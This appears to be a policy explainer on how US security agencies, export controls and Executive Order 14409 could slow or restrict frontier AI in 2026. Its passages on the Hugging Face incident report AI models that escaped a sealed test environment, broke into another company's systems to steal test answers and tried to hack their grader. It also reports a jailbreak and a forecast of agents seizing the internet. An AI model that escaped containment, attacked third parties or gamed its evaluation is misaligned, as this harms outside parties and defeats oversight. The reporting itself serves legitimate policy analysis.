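# Security agencies as regulators of frontier AI: where military and strategic priorities differ from AI safety

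## What does it mean to slow frontier AI, and who could order it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build these models quickly. In 2026 several of their leaders and more than a thousand of their employees called for ways to slow that work down. They turned to the US government because no company wanted to slow down alone. In the United States, much of the power to slow AI may go to security agencies, meaning military, intelligence and other bodies whose main task is national security. Their first concern is military and strategic advantage, and a more capable model is one source of it. An agency that wants a model for its own use might also decide whether that model is too dangerous to build or release.

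### Four ways to slow down

"Pacing" has become the usual word for deliberately limiting how fast companies train frontier AI, release it or use it to build its successor. A company first trains a model on large numbers of chips, then tests it, often puts it to work on the company's own research, and finally offers it to customers. A slowdown can come at any of these points:

- Delaying a release. OpenAI put off the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6 after US officials raised concerns about its capabilities, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).
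- Restricting who gets access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons, to limit foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*
- Pausing training or a line of research. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).
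- Limiting the use of a model to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop its successor.

Delays and access limits still let a company run the model on its own computers, where some of the most worrying behaviour of 2026 began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI described one of the models as an internal prototype it had never meant to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. Limits on training or internal use could have, but only if someone outside the company knew how it was training and using its models.

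People who favour pacing mean different things by it. Researchers at the think tank IFP called the term vague and proposed a narrow version. Government and industry would agree in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and set thresholds. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its staff and computing power towards safety research, society's defences, or spreading the use of existing models. Under this scheme, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defined pacing as control over when AIs above a set level of capability are created, in one country or worldwide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but ruled out a halt to training.

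The power needed to slow frontier AI depends on what "slow" means. IFP's version could rely largely on incentives. Delaying a given level of capability until a given date would probably require an authority that can stop a company from training a model at all.

### Safety and security

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and hostile use.

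The same measure often serves both national security and AI safety. For example, security agencies and safety researchers both want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, protected from theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, can run it without the developer's monitoring, and can try to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Security agencies see such a theft as giving a rival an expensive strategic asset, while safety researchers see a dangerous system that nobody responsible can monitor or correct. IFP has recommended that the Department of War (the current name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and civilian model testers agree on common guidelines for protecting weights.

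Even perfect protection against spies would do nothing about misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from what its developers intended. If people can no longer correct or stop such a system, they have lost control of it. The break-in at Hugging Face was far milder than that, but it started inside OpenAI, during the company's own testing. Security skills did help Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests. That stopped the damage but did not explain why the models had behaved as they did, which is a question about training rather than security.

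Concern about loss of control is older than this incident. In a 2022 survey cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5 per cent. When the question named loss of control as the cause, the typical answer rose to 10 per cent. One route to disaster cannot be likelier than disaster by any route, so the answers are poor estimates of probability, but they do show that many in the field took the possibility seriously before any model had broken out of a test.

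### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, and the software developer Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 at the start of August. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that once this happens, capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control. In their view, society may then need to buy time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

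The signatories are asking for the option to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They describe a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might be better off if they all slowed, but any company that slows alone loses ground to the rest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

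Senior figures signed the letter, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Still, the signatories were a small part of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count from the first evening, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn, which found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Some critics thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that talk of security measures and oversight made the problem sound easier than it is.

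The letter's signatories gave no evidence in the text. IFP examined their claims and found real support for the first one, that AI is taking over more and more AI research. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need for them, has been doubling about every seven months. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR has more than 99 per cent of the tasks automated by 2032. It was less clear whether this has already sped up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's own measurements showed a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP had mostly qualitative arguments about the danger itself, and it concluded that they justified preparation.

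### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. One reason was recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build their own more capable successors, which he wrote had driven a sharp acceleration since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He offered this forecast as a worry, and based it on one incident and a rate of progress.

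He also said he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because safety researchers had little to study. Models were too weak to act in the world or seriously deceive anyone. Researchers have plenty to study in current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. This needs government support because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

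The other company heads answered within hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Altman also agreed, and he was the only one of them to make a specific commitment, promising to admit independent evaluators on the same terms (post reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026).

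Others distrusted the companies making the appeal. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who remains influential there, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and wanted regulation. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Sacks and Karpf want very different policies, but both give reasons not to rely on the companies' word in setting the pace of AI.

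By early December the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Amodei had outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no new law.

Sacks and others objected that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Amodei accepted part of this objection, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Even a slowdown undertaken purely for safety would therefore require an estimate of that lead, which would involve intelligence agencies because they track rivals' secret technical progress.

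### The US bodies

Six federal bodies matter most here. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government posts, described their duties in June 2026.

| Body | Main task | Place in government |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Fights wars and deters them; buys AI for the armed forces and sets rules for its military use | Cabinet department |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers signals intelligence, breaks codes and protects government networks | Part of the Department of War; its director also commands US Cyber Command |
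| Director of National Intelligence | Leads the intelligence agencies and sets priorities for collecting intelligence on foreign AI | Separate office that reports to the president |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends civilian federal networks and helps to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water | Part of the Department of Homeland Security |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Runs export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses | Part of the Commerce Department |
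| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models, under voluntary agreements with their developers | Part of the Commerce Department, within its standards institute, NIST |

CAISI is the closest thing to a civilian body for judging frontier models. IFP wants it to be the government's central hub for AI expertise, with the Commerce Department in the lead and the NSA focusing on cyber threats and the companies' security. IFP estimates that this would need a budget of at least $84 million a year. IFP also argues that managing the pace of AI requires a state authority trusted by other governments, both political parties, industry and the public, and that the United States does not yet have the institutions for this.

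The NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent, according to Horizon, while CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, lets the NSA's director determine which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities, and gives NIST only a consulting role. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

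## What authority do US security agencies have over frontier models now?

The NSA has no clear legal power to make a company hand over a model or withhold it from release, even if the agency's director has labelled the model a covered frontier model. The president and the Commerce and Treasury departments hold most of the powers that can force a company to act. Congress created these powers for foreign trade, wartime production and government purchasing, and none of them clearly covers a company that trains a model on its own computers in the United States.

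### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is about defending computer networks against hackers who use AI. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave three officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through NIST's director).

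The scheme begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that passes a certain threshold on these tests becomes a covered frontier model. In making this determination, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is not on this list, so it has no guaranteed say in the determination, though it does have a say in how officials build the tests. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also judges each model against it. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) took it to mean that the NSA decides which systems qualify, as most people have.

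Models are covered only for their cyber capabilities, so one that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. This gap may be smaller in practice, because models that are very capable in one technical field tend to be capable in others, but nobody outside the government can check where the threshold for coverage lies. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, saw the focus on cyber capabilities as part of a continuing shift towards AI security and away from AI safety, which had been a concern of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

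Everything after the determination is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners' early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure. Because the signed text places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, the public may wait longer than 30 days. News reports often incorrectly describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

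The signed order does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported before the signing that the draft would put this question off. The order contains no pass mark and no power to refuse a release. It also gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for such requirements, but section 5 of the order leaves intact whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The clause is thus weaker than Defense One reported when it wrote that agencies are forbidden to impose these requirements. Later in June the Commerce Department used one of these existing powers, export control, against Anthropic's newest models.

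Section 2 of the order has CISA help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Under the order, covered models are therefore both systems to inspect before release and defensive tools to make more widely available.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. The draft, which Gizmodo published in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed the government up to 90 days of early access. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks had reportedly taken the industry's concerns to him the night before, arguing that the companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might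 one day become compulsory.

The signed order cut the maximum to 30 days, although some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). He had a point, since a developer can probably fit in a month of government testing during its own final checks. That makes the scheme more acceptable to companies but less useful for slowing them down.

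The other notable change was that the signed version gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, a role in designing the scheme. The draft required officials to consult NIST's director but did not mention the secretary. The NSA director's power of determination and the licensing clause are the same in both versions. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", since Trump then signed practically the same document.

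### How a voluntary scheme can still constrain

Early access lets officials object while the developer can still easily change its plans. Even without an order, an objection puts pressure on the developer, because the government buys its products and can restrict its exports.

The NSA can also assess a model whether or not its developer takes part in the program. Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The government shares the results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn exactly why its model exceeded the threshold or how it could have stayed below it.

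The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined. Companies that stay out may then face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. The firm also noted that federal agencies usually publish a proposed standard and invite comments on it, which they cannot do with classified criteria. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because their own governments may object if they give an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

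Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement as soft compliance, in which a company cannot refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. Her assessment appears in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The events of the summer fit her description. Later in the month of the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials had approved. Fear of similar treatment may explain this decision, but OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful, including the blame it would face if someone used the model in a serious attack.

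This kind of pressure works best on companies that the government knows about and that have a lot to lose. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if a major developer declined to join, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the danger. It also noted that if the scheme succeeded, the government would hold sensitive details about many frontier models, which would be an attractive target for hackers.

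### What the government did next

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework had been completed by its deadline, but declined to disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was unclear afterwards whether the text was final, and attendees discussed holding another event.

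The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order did not require publication. The benchmark was always going to be classified, but the framework also contains procedural rules, such as how the government must protect a company's secrets, and the reason for hiding those is less obvious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

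CAISI may also be publishing less. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major models before and after release, but never required it to publish its findings.

Officials told the companies at the August briefing that they would not test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves a large gap in testing, because checks before release matter most for these models. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can change or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

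The NSA wanted access to more models than the order covers. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience on 27 August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing the security of classified networks with it. Kosiba did not disclose whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model. His remarks were as much about using AI as about testing it, and a separate presidential directive from June, NSPM-11, encourages that use.

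Defense One also cited New York Times reporting that the NSA was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos. The agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. When Commerce restricted Mythos 5 in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to it, although the agency was about to become the government's chief evaluator of such models.

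By December there were signs that the NSA was doing more than testing models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he described the result as in some ways like a secret regulatory regime. He also reported that the government had asked for a pause in some research relevant to breaking encryption. He named no sources for the claim about rejected models and did not identify the models, so readers cannot tell whether officials ordered the companies to stop or persuaded them. If the account is right, the NSA has been influencing release decisions under an order that gives it no authority to do so.

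### The Super Intelligence Force

As of early August, the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were jointly leading the White House's work on AI oversight, with no single official in charge. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton's oversight extends to the NSA.

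Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

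Trump described the White House AI task force's main task as ensuring that America continues to lead the world in the technology while protecting Americans' interests. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle. The headline suggests that it also aims to avoid too much regulation. This is an odd assignment for a body that might have to slow companies down, although the task force could still recommend something its founder did not expect.

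Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day clock. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027. Members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last seems to include AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, which the NSA's benchmark does not measure. Members did not discuss new laws or rules. No report from the force had appeared by early December.

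Michael, a defence official, is responsible for building a system through which companies would alert the government early to breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the companies' White House accord. The force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". But Trump created the force by announcement, and Congress has given it no powers of its own. To enforce that warning, its members would have to use the powers of the agencies they lead or ask another department to use its powers.

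### Laws that can compel a developer

Four sets of laws give the government some power to compel a developer. None of them names the NSA as the body that decides.

| Law | Who uses it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Transfers of a model or the technology behind it to foreign countries or foreign persons without a licence |
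| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president, who has delegated parts of it to several departments, including War and Commerce | Other work that competes with government orders for scarce resources |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president, usually through Treasury or Commerce | Transactions with a foreign interest, during a declared national emergency |
| Supply-chain laws for federal purchasing | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Homeland Security and heads of other agencies | Government purchases from a company that officials consider a security risk, and some uses of its products by contractors |

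Export control has affected frontier models most directly so far. The Commerce Department can require an individual company to get a licence without first writing an industry-wide rule, and the Department of War helps review licence applications. The controls also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export unless the employee holds a green card. A company that cannot quickly separate its foreign users and staff from the rest may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

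Commerce's legal authority over AI services is less certain. Its older guidance treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export, because the user never receives the software. In the summer, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain the basis for its restrictions on Anthropic. Openly published software generally falls outside export control, so the law can do little to restrict open-weight models after their release.

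The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities and require companies to fill national defence orders before others. It also lets the government demand information from industry. In 2023 Biden used this part of the act to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety test results. Trump later ended the requirement. In principle, a president might use the allocation power to move computing chips away from a training run, though that would be a considerable stretch for a law meant to increase production. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

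A lesser-known part of the act might be more useful for pacing AI development. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. Competitors that wanted to slow down together might be able to use it if officials accepted that a slowdown served national defence.

The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only against a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. A president could use it to block a foreign investment in an AI company or cut off certain foreign customers. Most frontier companies have foreign investors and customers, so a determined government might claim a foreign interest in almost anything they do, but courts might not accept that claim. The act also protects the flow of information and informational materials across borders, and federal judges relied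 partly on that protection when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Companies could argue that a language model's answers deserve the same protection.

Security officials' main direct power to compel AI companies comes from supply-chain laws. Using these laws can cost a company a lot of money and put pressure on its other customers, but the company can still train models and sell them to everyone else. In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the military's use of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

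### What no current law clearly authorises

No statute clearly lets officials order a US company to stop training a model because the model might be unsafe, limit how the company uses a model internally (for example, to build the next one), or require safety improvements before it sells a model to Americans. These are the powers that would matter most in an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

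It is doubtful that security agencies can even require developers to submit models for testing. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld, in *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, that existing national security laws offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". In his view, a president cannot go further than a voluntary scheme without Congress. This is one executive's reading of the law, and no court has settled the question. The 2023 reporting requirement is consistent with his reading, because Biden required developers to hand over information about their models but not the models themselves.

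Criminal law applies only after someone has committed a crime, and a training run that might produce a dangerous model is not a crime. Executive Order 14409 requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and Ropes & Gray thought that companies might also face legal risk if their AI agents enter other systems without permission.

A strict export licence requirement might be the closest thing to a domestic stop order. Frontier companies employ many researchers from abroad, and a rule against sharing a model's technology with them could halt work on it. The government would have to justify the requirement by citing who abroad might obtain the model, even if its concern was what the model might do at home. Judges could be sceptical of a president who claimed a broader power without a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman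 could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

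## What happened when the US government held models back?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued the only publicly known order to hold back a frontier model, which led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. In the other known cases, officials made requests. OpenAI limited the release of one model after officials raised concerns, and by the autumn AI companies had stopped some of their research on breaking encryption, reportedly because the government asked them to. As far as the public record shows, officials worried about misuse, foreign access and theft, and none of the known cases clearly began with a fear that people might lose control of a model.

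### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person". The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the letter to a scramble that began about 24 hours earlier. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

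The letter restricted only foreigners. The day after it arrived, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) described it as a directive to halt foreign use. But Anthropic concluded that it had to switch the models off for everyone. Export law defines a foreign person by citizenship and immigration status, so blocking users outside the United States would not have been enough. An Indian student using Fable 5 in Ohio is also a foreign person, and a company that knows most customers by an email address and a payment card cannot easily identify that student. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who may have included people able to help repair the safeguards.

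Very little is public about the flaw. Lutnick gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Rasser. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked the finding, or whether Anthropic had a real chance to answer it first. These details matter because people have found jailbreaks for practically every major model. Some produce help that anyone could find in a textbook, while others might help a criminal do something new. Whether an 18-day shutdown was sensible or absurd could depend on which kind this was.

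Amazon also had conflicting interests as a source. It has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but also develops competing models. Rasser objects that the government had no trusted process for testing the claim, so it ended up taking one company's word over another's. He does not accuse Amazon of acting in bad faith.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. But the government acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, which gives some support to the simpler explanation that it was responding to what Amazon said. Bad relations could still help explain why officials chose such a severe measure so quickly. Rasser thinks a fair-minded observer could suspect personal animosity, though his argument for a better process does not depend on it.

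The measure also fit the danger poorly. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the letter would have let Americans keep using both models. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from its foreign customers. To address the jailbreak itself, officials could have asked Anthropic to repair the safeguard, or to switch off the riskiest functions and leave the rest available. Export control was the tool they already had. Trump's executive order, signed ten days earlier, had set up only a voluntary scheme, which officials had not yet designed.

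An administration that opposed AI regulation had in effect imposed a worldwide ban on two of the most capable American models. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act and its rules for "deemed exports", which cover the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The usual example is an engineer from abroad who reads restricted blueprints at an American factory and might take the knowledge home.

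A customer who types a question into Fable 5 does not fit this picture well, because the customer only sends and receives text. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, a model hosted on American servers stays in the United States even while a foreigner uses it.

The government could reply that if a model explains how to build something that export law controls, the explanation might count as controlled technology, which crosses the border when a customer abroad reads it. This argument would support limits on certain answers, but it is much harder to apply to every use of a model, since a customer in France who asks for help with a cover letter learns nothing that the law controls. Officials could also argue that using a powerful model gives a foreign rival nearly the same benefit as owning it. That is a good reason for Congress to write a law on remote access, but it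 does not show that Congress has already written one.

Commerce has a stronger case on employees. A foreign engineer who can copy the weights or read the training code receives the technology itself, like the engineer with the blueprints. The case is stronger still when a company installs a copy of the model in a data centre abroad, because the software then leaves the country. The letter's legal basis was therefore weakest for ordinary customers, whom it affected most.

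Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first legal challenge on 23 June. It argued that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority" the government could plausibly cite. Legion may have needed to make such a broad claim because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the law ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to show that officials acted entirely outside their powers, not just that they acted carelessly.

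Legion faced other obstacles. Lutnick had written to Anthropic, which then chose to shut down for everyone, so the government could argue that the company's decision had harmed any customer the letter did not restrict. The return of Fable 5 a week after the filing may have weakened the suit further, because federal courts generally do not rule on a restriction that has ended. They make an exception when the government could easily reimpose the restriction, which Commerce could do with another letter. On 23 July, a month after the filing, Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

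### Requests in place of orders

Later in June, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners that officials had approved, and it delayed the full rollout. Over the summer, officials reportedly also asked Anthropic to delay wider access to its Mythos-class models. Neither delay involved a known legal order.

OpenAI's staged release did less damage than the Anthropic shutdown because approved partners could use GPT-5.6 while everyone else waited. It also resembled the executive order's trusted-partner scheme, which was not ready until August, so officials were in effect already running a version of the scheme by agreement.

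A request leaves outsiders much less to examine than a licence requirement does. When Commerce requires a licence, a company can apply for one, and a customer can at least try to sue. If a company instead agrees to wait, a judge has nothing to review, and competitors cannot tell whether they would be treated the same way.

The delay these requests caused is also hard to measure. Companies often release a model in stages, and only OpenAI knows how quickly it would have released GPT-5.6 if nobody in Washington had objected. Fable 5, by contrast, was already on sale when Commerce acted, so anyone could count the days until it came back.

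### The pause in encryption research

In the autumn the government went further and asked companies to stop a line of research. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. AI models had become good enough at mathematics to make progress on some of these problems.

According to VandeHei, talks between the companies and the administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not done so yet, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and finish it.

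Reports differ on who made the request and which companies complied. VandeHei attributed the request to the administration and said it was unclear whether every company had paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the NSA had made the request and all three companies had complied. Anthropic had held off since October, according to one of them, and Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. The Information had already reported a pause at OpenAI.

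On 8 December the NSA said that it was not slowing AI and disputed the reports of a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A pause in code-breaking research would not necessarily slow AI as a whole, so the agency could deny slowing AI even if it had requested such a pause. The request could also have come from elsewhere in the administration.

The government probably did make some kind of request. Axios, Reuters and the New York Times all reported one, and Sam Altman spoke on a podcast as though the government had taken charge of the matter. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. His remarks don't quite confirm a request, but they would be odd if officials had left the companies alone.

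The pause did not stop all publication. On 30 November, Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the newest encryption standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had first shared the results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic may have finished that work before October, or the request may have covered only attacks on the encryption that most people use today.

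On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office warned the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Their statement, which the NSA published, described no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the call to replace older encryption. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

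Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods and the exact dates secret, and began strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models. They did not mention a pause, but they defended the research in what reads like a polite objection, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

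### Which encryption did the companies weaken?

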